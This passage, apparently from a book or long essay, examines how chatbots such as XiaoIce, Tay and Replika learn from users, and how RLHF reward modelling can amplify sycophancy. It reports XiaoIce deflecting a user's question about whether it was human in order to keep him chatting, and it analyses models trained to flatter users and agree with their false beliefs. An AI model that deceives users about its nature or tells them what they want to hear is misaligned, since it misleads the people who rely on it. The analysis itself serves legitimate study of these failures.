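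The plan gave the crowd less influence over Iruda's opinions. Iruda would still learn how young people talk from users' messages, but Scatter Lab's guidelines would determine which attitudes it could learn from them. The joke about the sprained ankle would still be hard to screen. Three careful reviewers could all approve it, and they would be right about the message she sent to her boyfriend, but Iruda would be sending it to someone else.

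## How XiaoIce selected its users' words for personality and engagement

Scatter Lab did not set guidelines on what Iruda could learn until the bot had embarrassed the company. Microsoft had already been selecting XiaoIce's material for years. Its engineers chose a personality for the bot, kept stored lines that fit it, and favored those most likely to keep a user chatting. Zhou and colleagues, who worked for Microsoft, describe each step but give few of the figures an outsider would need to check their account.

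### One message through the system

In one example, a user tells XiaoIce that he is nervous because his company has entered him in a singing competition. XiaoIce mentions its idol, Ashin, a singer in the band Mayday. Later the user writes, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

The program first adds any context the message needs to be understood on its own. This message already names Ashin, so it needs no change. In his next message, the user writes that he neither likes nor dislikes "him", and the program replaces "him" with "Ashin" before searching. When the user later answers "Okay" to the offer of a song, the program expands this to "Okay, send The Time Machine."

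XiaoIce then writes two short descriptions, one of the user and one of the reply it should give. The user is a quiet 25-year-old salesman with no strong opinion about the singer Ashin, and the reply should sound like a happy 18-year-old girl who likes him. Microsoft's rules set the reply's mood and opinion based on the user's, so the program is set to answer cheerfully before it looks at anything people have said.

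The possible replies come from three places. The program takes up to 400 replies to similar messages from a database of message-and-reply pairs. A neural network composes up to 20 more, such as "Why not?" The program also takes up to 400 sentences from public lectures and quotations in the news, which nobody wrote as replies. To find useful ones, it adds related subjects to the search. If someone asks about Beijing, it also looks for the Great Wall at Badaling and Beijing snacks.

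The ranker scores these candidates, up to 820 of them, on whether each one follows from the message, suits the whole conversation and matches the description of the reply. For a reply from the database, the score also depends on how closely the old message resembles the new one. The system then picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold. The user got the reply "Why not? You don't like him?"

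Because of the random choice, XiaoIce can give different answers to a repeated question. Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft group behind XiaoIce, gives an example in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016). When somebody asked three times what it was doing, XiaoIce first said it was chatting, then said it was also playing Minesweeper and wearing a face mask, and finally asked whether this was the only sentence the person knew. Wang considers this variety human. The same random choice would make Cleverbot contradict itself, but Microsoft had removed many possible contradictions from XiaoIce beforehand by keeping only lines that suited one character.

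If no candidate reply is good enough, or if the user's message contains something improper, XiaoIce sends a line that Microsoft's staff wrote. The engineers avoided "I don't know" because it is dull. They preferred lines such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?", which give the user a reason to write again.

### Whose words suited an 18-year-old girl

To design XiaoIce's persona for the Chinese messaging app WeChat, Microsoft collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not. Someone whose conversations contained inappropriate requests, swearing or bullying was not desired. Most of the desired people turned out to be young women, so Microsoft made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. (Wang had described a 17-year-old, and Shum and colleagues a 19-year-old.)

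Zhou and colleagues do not report how many people in the original sample were young women, so the finding doesn't show that young women were more courteous than others. If young women made up 70% of both the original sample and the desired people, they were no more courteous than anyone else. The finding shows only that most of the people whose conversations Microsoft approved of were young women, not that people want to talk to a young woman.

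The persona then determined which lines XiaoIce could use. Microsoft had gathered pairs of messages and replies from social networks, forums, bulletin boards and comments on news stories. It kept only pairs whose reply was empathetic and suited the persona, and it removed personal details, misspellings and "inappropriate content". It filtered the sentences from lectures and news reports in a similar way.

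Scatter Lab had restricted Iruda's database to sentences by women in their twenties. Microsoft's looser rule could admit a middle-aged man's sentence if it sounded like XiaoIce. But the filter also used the writer's profile where Microsoft had one, and these profiles included age and gender. The same joke may therefore have been more likely to pass if a young woman had made it. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how much the profile counted or what share of sentences the filter rejected.

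The filter still let through retorts like "Not as shameless as you", and Wang writes that the bot could become impatient or lose its temper. Microsoft had excluded bullies when it chose whom XiaoIce should resemble, but it wanted a girl with some spirit, and users evidently liked being teased.

Those users may have had little in common with the women who inspired the persona. NextDraft's *Me, Myself and AI* quotes a later article from the Chinese magazine Sixth Tone, which described XiaoIce's fans as mostly male and often on low incomes. If both accounts are right, Microsoft modelled the bot on the people it found most agreeable, but the bot attracted a rather different group.

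### What counted as a good reply

People trained the ranker by scoring replies in 50,000 conversations on a scale from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to drive it forward). They also gave lower scores to replies that were irrelevant or lacked empathy.

These examples come from Zhou and colleagues:

| What the user wrote | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I did not pass the exam. | It depends on whom you compare against. | Don't worry, try it next time. | At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass. |
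| I feel so stupid. | The elephant has a high IQ. | Learn more and improve yourself. | That is what lots of smart people say about themselves. |
| I have a pain in my stomach. | Exercise is good for your health. | Have you been drinking hot water? | Come and talk to me, just distract yourself. |

The replies rated 2 for the exam and for feeling stupid are kinder or wittier than the alternatives, and plenty of people would be glad to get them. For the stomach ache, asking about hot water, a common home remedy in China, at least addresses the complaint, but inviting the person to keep chatting scores higher. Someone with appendicitis would be better off ending the conversation and seeing a doctor.

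The scale uses a single rating for whether a reply is caring and whether it will keep the user talking. These judgements usually agree, but a reply that is caring because it ends the conversation has no obvious rating. Microsoft made exceptions, such as suggesting late at night that the user go to bed, but it had to add them as separate rules.

The labellers were applying Microsoft's standard, so the ranker reflected the company's taste more than the crowd's. Users had an influence later, when Microsoft gave new components to some of them and checked whether people talked for longer, or more of them became active, than with the old version. Microsoft also had XiaoIce change the subject when a user's replies became bland, such as "OK" or "I see". The program chose the new subject partly by how popular it was and how often users had accepted it before. In a month-long test, these changes of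 subject added half a turn to the average conversation.

### A database of its own conversations

By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. Microsoft had saved these since the launch and had more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. In January 2016, Wang said that past conversations made up 26% of the bot's conversational data and announced that XiaoIce had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". Because the 26% is a share of stored data rather than replies, it can't be compared with the 70% to measure how fast the loop grew.

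It is also unclear who wrote the lines, since the program could save either side of a conversation. If a user writes "I did not pass the exam" and XiaoIce replies with a joke, the program can save the joke and use it for the next person who fails. Somebody may have posted that joke on a forum years earlier, or the neural network may have generated it. The program can instead save what the user says next. In one conversation, XiaoIce asks a man what the woman who rejected him said, and he answers that she is in love with someone from college. Cleverbot would have stored his answer as a reply to that question and might have sent it to a stranger.

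Zhou and colleagues do not say whether XiaoIce stored its own side of conversations, the users' side or both. If it mostly reused its own replies, the 30 billion pairs contained far fewer new human opinions than one would expect from their number. If it reused what people told it, many users wrote its replies without knowing it, like the women whose messages Iruda repeated. The first seems more likely for most of the replies, because XiaoIce's own lines had already passed the persona filter and would presumably pass it again, whereas a salesman's account of his day would not.

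If XiaoIce reused its own replies, the kinds its ranker preferred would become more common. Suppose people answer "I did not pass the exam" with a joke half the time and with advice the other half, and the ranker lets through jokes twice as often. XiaoIce will then joke in 67% of its replies. If it draws only on its own replies from the previous round, jokes rise to 80%, then 89%. If it instead takes 70% of its material each round from its own replies and 30% from new human conversations, jokes level off at about 86%.

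These numbers are invented, and the effect would be weaker if Microsoft deleted duplicates. But in a loop like this, even a mild preference can make the bot's replies drift far from what people originally said, without anyone changing their opinion. The neural network learned from the same database, so it would have drifted too. Existor had rules to stop bots from adding lines to Cleverbot's database, while Microsoft welcomed its own bot's conversations as a source of data.

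### More turns per session

XiaoIce's main measure of success, conversation-turns per session (CPS), rose quickly in the first two years and then stayed level.

| Generation | Launched | CPS | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
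| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

By comparison, Zhou and colleagues report 1 to 3 turns per session for digital assistants, 14.6 for the latest Alexa chatbots and 9 for conversations between people. A longer conversation is not necessarily a better one, although they present XiaoIce's lead over human conversation as an achievement. Two friends can agree on lunch in six messages, and people often stop chatting because they have something else to do.

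The largest jump in conversation turns per session (CPS), from 7 to 19, came with the generation that added pictures and voice. Zhou and colleagues found that commenting on pictures doubled the CPS of conversations that included them, so some of the increase came from giving people more to do rather than from better words. The neural generator arrived after CPS had reached 23. It added half a turn to ordinary chat in a two-week test, but the overall average did not change, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to new features that let people finish tasks quickly.

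Zhou and colleagues average CPS over millions of active users for one to six months, which they argue keeps a bot from raising it with simple tricks. If XiaoIce answered everything with "I don't understand, what do you mean?", many users would explain themselves, and each explanation would count as a turn. But people soon tire of a bot that never understands them, so the trick fails in the long run. A weather report, by contrast, shortens today's conversation but may bring the user back tomorrow.

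This answers the trick well, but averaging over active users creates another problem. Suppose a bot has 100 users who each chat once a week. If ten devoted users average 100 turns a session and the other 90 average five, the CPS is 14.5. If those 90 get bored and leave, the CPS rises to 100, even though the bot has lost 90% of its users.

Microsoft also tracked the number of active users, which should reveal such a loss. However, Zhou and colleagues explain "active" as "subscribed", so the 660 million may include people who had stopped chatting but never unsubscribed. In some tests, the number still showed gains that CPS missed. When Microsoft added the component that detects users' feelings, CPS barely changed, but the number of active users on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

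### When long conversations are a bad sign

Averaging conversation length over the long run doesn't protect against dependence, because a user who can't stop talking to XiaoIce raises the average month after month. A 23-turn conversation counts the same whether the user goes to bed comforted or is talking to avoid calling a friend.

XiaoIce's longest written conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. Zhou and colleagues checked that the user was human, and they list the conversation among their evidence that XiaoIce was achieving its goal of long-term relationships. Microsoft's 30-minute timeout forces a break, but the description mentions nothing to stop the user from starting again immediately. The timeout may also cause one evening's conversation to be counted as several shorter sessions.

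XiaoIce's designers warn that its "perfect" personality, which no human could match, might give users unrealistic expectations and lead to addiction. They also ask whether a user should stay in control if she is isolating herself by talking only to XiaoIce. They answer that XiaoIce should help people connect with one another, and that nobody should be confused about whether they are talking to a machine.

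XiaoIce didn't always follow that last rule. In a conversation that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, a new user asks whether it is human, and it replies that he will know after chatting with it more. It answers "So what? I won't be indifferent to you" only after he suggests that it is a chatbot. Cleverbot had falsely claimed to be human because its users were human. XiaoIce's first reply was true enough, but it delayed the answer and gave him a reason to keep chatting.

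Many users became attached to XiaoIce. CNN's *Microsoft's Chinese chatbot won't talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (2016) reports that a quarter of users had told XiaoIce they loved it. Wang observed that conversations peaked close to midnight, when people can feel most alone. Chen (2021) interviewed a woman who worked long hours in a big city and had given her XiaoIce companion a name like that of a man she secretly liked. "He will always be there," she said. Danit Gal, an expert in AI ethics at the University of Cambridge, told Chen that such users trick themselves into thinking the system returns their feelings, when it has none. Sixth Tone reported similar concerns about vulnerable groups, though the company behind XiaoIce insisted it had systems to protect users.

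None of this proves that XiaoIce made people lonelier. The woman in the city had little time for friends before she found it, and Shum and colleagues report that users said talking to XiaoIce gave them emotional support and a more positive outlook. Microsoft could have tested this by giving the 30-minute timeout to a random half of its users and asking everyone a few months later how often they saw their friends. It had run many experiments of this kind to increase engagement, but Zhou and colleagues report none on loneliness.

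### Whether China explains the difference from Tay

XiaoIce had been running for almost two years when Tay launched and failed within a day. Microsoft described the United States as a "radically different cultural environment" from China, and several journalists thought this explained the different outcomes. Vanian (2016) argued in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that XiaoIce had learned from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably have stopped any trolls. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, who added that people also restrain themselves when they fear losing their accounts.

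Chinese users were not especially polite to XiaoIce. In July 2014, two months after its launch, a Chinese journalist asked XiaoIce why it didn't get angry when so many people mocked and insulted it. Microsoft would also have had little reason to separate the users it wanted from the rest if everyone had been polite. Censors may have deleted posts about the Tiananmen Square massacre, but they evidently left plenty of swearing and bullying for Microsoft to remove.

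Zo, which replaced Tay, is a better test because it faced the same public. *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) reported in December that Microsoft was testing Zo on the messaging app Kik. eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* noted that it seemed to be based on XiaoIce and was harder than Tay to trick into objectionable remarks. When Quartz published *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, Zo had held more than 100 million conversations and made some offensive remarks, but nothing comparable to Tay's first day. An operator could therefore keep a chatbot running among American users if it strictly limited what the chatbot discussed.

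Users of 4chan, the message board that had gone after Tay, also attacked Mitsuku, another English-language chatbot. Lauren Kunze, the head of Pandorabots, which hosts Mitsuku, told Quartz that they had organised several attempts to corrupt it. She said these failed because a human supervisor has to approve anything the bot learns before it can use that with everybody. Kunze was describing her own company's success, but her account fits what happened to Tay, where trolls succeeded because a command let them bypass selection.

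Merity thought many of Tay's worst tweets were in its data before the launch. If so, Microsoft had let through lines that XiaoIce's filter might have caught, since few of them would have suited XiaoIce's persona of a sympathetic and affectionate girl.

XiaoIce may also have had a better reputation than Tay partly because fewer people saw its mistakes. According to Wang, most of its conversations were about private matters. An ugly reply in a private chat reaches one person, who may not mention it to anybody, while Tay's replies were public from the start. But XiaoIce was never entirely private. It was the sixth most active celebrity on Weibo within weeks of its launch, and users had posted six million of their conversations with it online by 2016, so somebody would have noticed if it had often praised Hitler.

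Careful selection and a less public setting can account for most of the difference between XiaoIce and Tay, without assuming that Chinese users behaved better. Censorship better explains XiaoIce's silence about Chinese politics, though even there it was less effective than Vanian and Bright supposed. The causes can't be separated completely, because Microsoft never ran XiaoIce in China without its filters, or in public in the United States. Zo doesn't separate them either, since it was both more heavily filtered and more private than Tay, and it attracted less attention.

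### The bots that Tencent took offline

In November 2016 CNN asked XiaoIce about subjects that the Chinese government restricts. When asked about the Dalai Lama, it replied, "If you like me, why would you talk like this to me?" It also avoided Tiananmen Square, President Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Criticizing Trump was not a crime in China, so the filter may have covered politics in general. Lui (2016) reports in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* that Microsoft admitted to filtering but would not say whether its reasons were political. Shum and colleagues write that a chatbot's replies should comply with "universal and local ethical standards", but they do not explain what to do when the two conflict.

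The filter was not thorough enough. In March 2017 the Chinese company Tencent introduced two chatbots on its messaging app QQ, according to ABC News' *Rogue chatbots taken offline in China* (2017). They were XiaoBing, which is Microsoft's XiaoIce under another spelling of its Chinese name, and BabyQ, which Tencent had developed with the Beijing company Turing Robot. By early August, users were sharing screenshots of both.

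When a user asked BabyQ whether it loved the Communist Party, it answered "No". When another wrote "Long live the Communist Party!", it asked, "Do you think such a corrupt and useless political system can live long?" XiaoBing caused offense with a joke about the "China dream", Xi's slogan for national revival. Darrow (2017) reports in *Uh Oh* that XiaoBing's China dream was "to go to America".

These quotations come from screenshots, and accounts of them differ. Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* attributes the joke about America to BabyQ. Reuters could not verify the exchange about the corrupt system. The "No" is more certain, because BusinessLIVE's *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017) found that a test bot on Turing Robot's website gave the same answer.

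Nobody established where the replies came from. Zhang Jinjun, an internet entrepreneur in Shenzhen, suggested to Radio Free Asia that BabyQ had used data from outside China's controlled internet or picked up its views from people it had chatted with. He thought a bot that talked to a million people would probably come to favour democracy. That is too hopeful, because one person's sarcastic answer can produce such a reply if the program happens to choose it. XiaoBing's joke is also the kind of reply XiaoIce's ranker was built to find, since it is short, cheeky and likely to get a response. It contains no swear words, and a censor would object to it only because of the question it answers.

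Tencent withdrew both bots, saying that independent companies provided them and that they were undergoing "adjustments". It did not mention politics. Liu, in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*, found it unclear whether the government had ordered the removal or Tencent had acted on its own. Radio Free Asia mentions online rumours that the police had summoned BabyQ's programmers. The title of a 2017 Reuters article, *Chinese chatbots re-educated to answer sensitive questions about the country*, indicates that the bots were later changed.

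Tencent may never have received an order, and it wouldn't have needed one, since every Chinese internet company knows what the authorities dislike. The users who shared the screenshots presumably enjoyed the replies, and Microsoft had approved XiaoBing for release, but neither mattered once the replies embarrassed the Party. Later Chinese chatbots are much more tightly controlled. *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three of them answered questions about human rights and China's political system with the Party's position, in almost identical words, however the questions were phrased.

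### Companions that users wanted to keep

The Chinese government has since also restricted emotional attachment, which XiaoIce's designers most wanted to create. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the change to worries about addiction and dependence, which a Chinese standards body had listed among the risks of humanlike AI in September 2025. New rules took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they forbid content that emotionally manipulates people into making questionable decisions, or that might cause extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent responded by closing companion services.

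Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate who had confided in a chatbot called Scaramouche for almost two years. Li told Fortune that losing him was like being "forced to be separated by our parents". Li's grief shows how strong the attachment was, but not whether it harmed Li. Both a regulator worried about dependence and someone who thought the companion had been a good friend would expect people to grieve.

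## How user ratings become a training target

XiaoIce's designers inferred what users liked mainly from how long they kept talking. Replika, a companion app from the company Luka, instead lets users rate its messages directly with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and its developers train the model on these votes.

### Replika's votes

*Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System* (Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev, 2017) describes a Replika system that still retrieved its replies. It represented messages and replies as lists of numbers, as Iruda later did, and picked the reply that best matched the message. The developers had trained it on 79 million pairs of tweets and replies to score real pairs higher than mismatched ones. At first it often repeated the user's message. Given "What is the purpose of dying?", it ranked that same question as the best reply, because the question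 matched itself more closely than anything else did. The developers largely fixed this by adding the user's message to the training data as an example of a bad reply.

Fedorenko's 2021 slides, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), describe a later design that, unlike that one, relied on users' votes. Replika had been paying OpenAI for replies from its GPT-3 model, and had kept those replies along with users' votes on them. To replace GPT-3, the developers trained GPT-2, a smaller generative model, on Twitter conversations and on the GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted. They judged each version by its share of upvotes and concluded that the final one was better than the GPT-3 model.

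GPT-3 generated the upvoted replies, and users only decided which ones the new model would learn from. Like XiaoIce's ranker, this filter changes the mix of replies. If GPT-3 generates equal numbers of flattering and candid replies, and users upvote 90% of the flattering ones and 60% of the candid ones, the new model will learn from a set that is 60% flattering.

Replika's developers acknowledge on their blog that votes can make the model "prioritize likability over accuracy". Users upvote replies that agree with them, so the model may start to agree too much. When a user mentions self-harm, the program switches from the generative model back to retrieval and picks from replies the company has selected for the purpose.

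### From votes to a reward

A comment on the discussion site Reddit may collect hundreds of upvotes because it is good or because it appeared early in a popular thread, so upvotes are hard to interpret. *Dialogue Response Ranking* (2020) reduces this problem by comparing pairs of replies for which such outside influences are small. The paper used 133 million of these pairs, based on upvotes and reply counts, to train a ranker that could then score replies from a generative model.

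RLHF usually starts from comparisons between answers. Suppose a user asks whether a poem is any good. A flattering answer calls it wonderful, and a candid one says the second verse doesn't work yet. The developer shows both answers to 100 raters, and 70 prefer the flattering one.

The reward model has to turn this vote into a score for each answer. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics that connects the scores of two answers to the share of people who will prefer one of them. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, then

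P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split. Adding the same number to both changes nothing, so only the difference between them matters. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted split is as close as possible to the real one, which here means a prediction of 0.7. Solving the formula for the difference gives

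*r*(flattering) − *r*(candid) = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

### From a reward to a trained model

The developer now trains the language model to earn high rewards. If nothing held it back, it would end up giving whichever answer scored highest every time, including strange answers that the reward model happened to overrate. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for departing from the starting model. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) the probability after training. For each request, training tries to maximise

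average of *r*(*y*) − β × average of ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where both averages are over the answers that the trained model gives. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as it moves away from where it started. The number β sets how much this counts. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets it chase the reward.

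There is an exact solution. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so extra probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. For answer *y*, that worth is *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. Setting it equal to some number *c* and solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp((*r*(*y*) − *c*)/β).

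The number *c* only makes the probabilities add up to one, so training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/β) and then rescales. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) build on the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, but their β is the inverse of this one, so it is large when training pushes hard. They note that real training only approximates this solution.

With two answers, the odds of flattery after training are the starting odds multiplied by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), where 0.7/0.3 is the raters' odds of preferring flattery. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, β = 1 reproduces the raters' 70/30 split. With β = 0.2, the odds rise to (0.7/0.3)^5, or about 69, and the model flatters 98.6% of the time.

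| β | Flattering answers if 70% of raters prefer them | Flattering answers if 51% of raters prefer them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 52.0% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 55.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 59.9% |
| 0.02 | More than 99.99% | 88.1% |

A majority of 70% becomes near-unanimity quite quickly. A bare majority takes much more pressure, but it gets there too.

The starting model also matters. If it flattered only 10% of the time, β = 1 would raise that to 21% and β = 0.2 would raise it to 88%. If it almost never flattered, even strong training would leave flattery rare, because training can only multiply the starting probability.

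A retrieval-based chatbot that picks at random from stored answers gives each kind of answer in the same proportion as people did, as in the earlier example of people who said they were human or robots. If 70 people had answered the question about the poem with flattery and 30 had answered candidly, 300 of every 1,000 users would get a candid answer, compared with 14 from the language model trained with β = 0.2.

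Developers can also favour the winning answer without retraining the model. In best-of-N selection, the program generates several answers and sends the one with the highest reward. Replika generated ten candidates for each message, though Fedorenko's slides do not explain how it chose among them. Suppose it sent the one with the highest reward, each candidate was equally likely to be flattering or candid, and flattering answers always scored higher. A user would then get a candid reply only if all ten candidates were candid, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The result would be the same whether 70% or 51% of raters had preferred flattery, because only the order of the scores matters.

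### What a vote leaves out

A reward difference of 0.85 measures how lopsided the vote was, not how much better the flattering answer is. The 70 raters who chose the flattering answer may have found it only slightly nicer, while the other 30 may have been about to send a poem to a publisher and badly needed the truth. The difference would also be 0.85 if a single undecided rater had seen the pair many times and chosen the flattering answer seven times out of ten.

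*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates how this can hurt people with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like hearing about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poor families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This makes things slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who can't afford college without help.

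As an invented example, suppose 80% of the customers are well off and lose one point each by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 50 points each. Customers then gain an average of 9.2 points when the chatbot mentions the grant. But the comparison records only that they prefer the answer without it by four to one. With β = 0.2, a chatbot that started out equally likely to mention the grant or omit it would end up mentioning it in about one answer in 1,000.

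Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The poorer students would vote the same way if they gained half a point instead of 50, even though mentioning the grant would then do more harm than good. Pooled votes do rank answers correctly in some cases, such as when raters differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be an advantage, since it keeps a few fanatics from outweighing everyone else.

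A vote also doesn't record the rater's reasons. One rater may prefer an answer because it is kind, another because it is short, and a third because it agrees with them. The reward model must infer what the winning answers have in common. On the Replika blog, the developers mention that when a user types "I'm not good enough", Replika may agree. They attribute this to the model taking the words at face value, but a model that had learned from thousands of upvotes to agree with people could easily make the same mistake.

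An ordinary reward model receives the request and the two answers, but no information about who compared them. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information "hidden context". In their example, the chatbot's developers might never learn that the poorer customers were the ones who wanted to hear about the grant, because the votes would look like random disagreement about a paragraph on financial aid.

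### An election nobody called

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons has to combine conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer gets a point for each answer a rater ranks below it. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs of answers equally often and that the reward model can fit any set of scores.

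Suppose ten raters rank three answers to the question about the poem. Each rater's first choice gets two points, the second choice one, and the last choice none.

| Answer | Rank given by six raters | Rank given by four raters | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise only | First | Third | 12 |
| Praise with one criticism | Second | First | 14 |
| Criticism only | Third | Second | 4 |

Praise with one criticism wins, although six of the ten raters prefer praise alone. Many people would be happy with this result, since nobody ranks the winner last. But the result depends on including the purely critical answer, which had no chance of winning. If the developer had left it out, praise alone would have won by six votes to four.

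Training can turn this into a large difference in behaviour. With β = 0.2 and equal starting odds, a model trained on the two-way comparison would give praise alone 88% of the time. If the reward model also learned from comparisons with the critical answer, that would fall to about 18%, even though no rater had changed their mind. The model would add a criticism to the praise in almost all other cases and hardly ever give the purely critical answer. A developer who decides which answers to show raters therefore helps determine what "the crowd" prefers, much as Microsoft did when it decided which lines XiaoIce could use.

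Raters can also gain by lying. Suppose three of the six who like praise best rank pure criticism, their least favorite, above praise with one criticism. The mixed answer drops to 11 points, pure criticism rises to 7, and their favorite, praise alone, wins with 12. Voting theorists have long known this weakness of the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits it.

### When training makes a model more sycophantic

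Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Shapira and colleagues studied a narrow form of it, in which the model goes along with a false belief revealed in the user's message, and asked when preference training makes this more common.

For a single request, training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when the average weight, exp(*r*/β), is higher among the starting model's answers that agree with the belief than among those that correct it. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model's answers were split between the two groups. If the model almost always corrected the user, training has little agreement to amplify.

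When training is gentle, comparing the average rewards for corrections and agreeing answers is enough to tell which the model will learn to favor. Stronger training can favor the group with the lower average. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth, which is exceptionally charming, gets 3. Corrections have the higher average, and if the model starts out evenly divided, gentle training with β = 5 lowers its rate of agreement from 50% to 47%. Stronger training with β = 0.5 gives the rare charming answers so much weight that agreement rises to 85%. A developer who tested only β = 5 would see agreement fall and conclude that the reward was safe.

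Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to how raters choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses the logarithm of the odds, one lopsided preference can outweigh several narrow ones. If 60% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth, the average reward still slightly favours correction. Raters can therefore mildly prefer agreement in most cases without making the model sycophantic, provided they overwhelmingly reject it in others.

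Raters who like to see users affirmed may reward agreement with a user who thinks climate change is a hoax and also with one who thinks it will end human life within a decade. This bias toward agreement has no political side, so a developer who balanced the opinions in the training data would still teach the model to agree with each user.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in it. They present this as an untested conjecture. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons are riskier than separate raters in this respect, because the user who presses the button usually wrote the request.

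They tested the central prediction on factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an unfounded doubt. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies earned the higher average reward. On the rest, the correcting replies scored at least as well.

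The researchers then used best-of-N selection to test the effect of optimizing for those rewards. As the number of candidate answers grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on questions where correction had. A model trained with full RLHF was also more sycophantic than its predecessor. This is good support for the theory, although factual questions are an easy case because raters can look up the answers. They can't look up whether a poem is wonderful, so they have less reason to reject praise they know to be exaggerated.

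Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If the flattering answer in the earlier example were also false, the amount would be 0.85, which would cancel the raters' preference, and the model would still give each answer half the time. The penalty doesn't make the model more honest than it was before training. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, even when it is only implied, and a way to know that the user is wrong. The researchers prove that this penalty is the smallest possible but do not test it. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already reduced sycophancy with a similar one.

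### Keeping the disagreement

A developer could also use distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that some raters love and others hate may have the same average score as one that everybody finds mediocre, but its range is wider.

One test used a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which question a rater had been answering, but it measured much more unexplained disagreement in the combined data than in either half. In one version, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the combined data.

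The disagreement mattered most for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A harmful answer can look very helpful, and an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored it above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, so that an answer had to be acceptable from both points of view. In the better of two versions, the failure rate fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement depended on using the bottom of the range. When the researchers used the average instead, the new method failed on 32% of the prompts, more than the ordinary model.

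This kind of caution protects whoever likes an answer least, even though that person may not deserve it, so somebody still has to decide which objections should count. If most raters thought a chatbot should talk about a lesbian couple as it would about any other couple, and a few were disgusted, their ratings would vary widely and the cautious score would be low. The program would treat their disgust like a warning about a dangerous instruction, and users would end up with something like Zo, which avoided discussing Muslims' lives as well as insulting Muslims.

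Other researchers, including Fleisig and colleagues (2023) and Baumler and colleagues (2023), model the disagreement among raters explicitly. If a developer also records who gave each rating, the reward model can learn that poorer students want to hear about the Pell Grant, and the chatbot can mention it only to them. But the reward model could also learn from the same records which users like to be flattered. The chatbot could then give candid answers to the 30% who prefer them and always flatter the other 70%, including those about to send their poems to a publisher.

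## Whose ratings count and how few people can steer them

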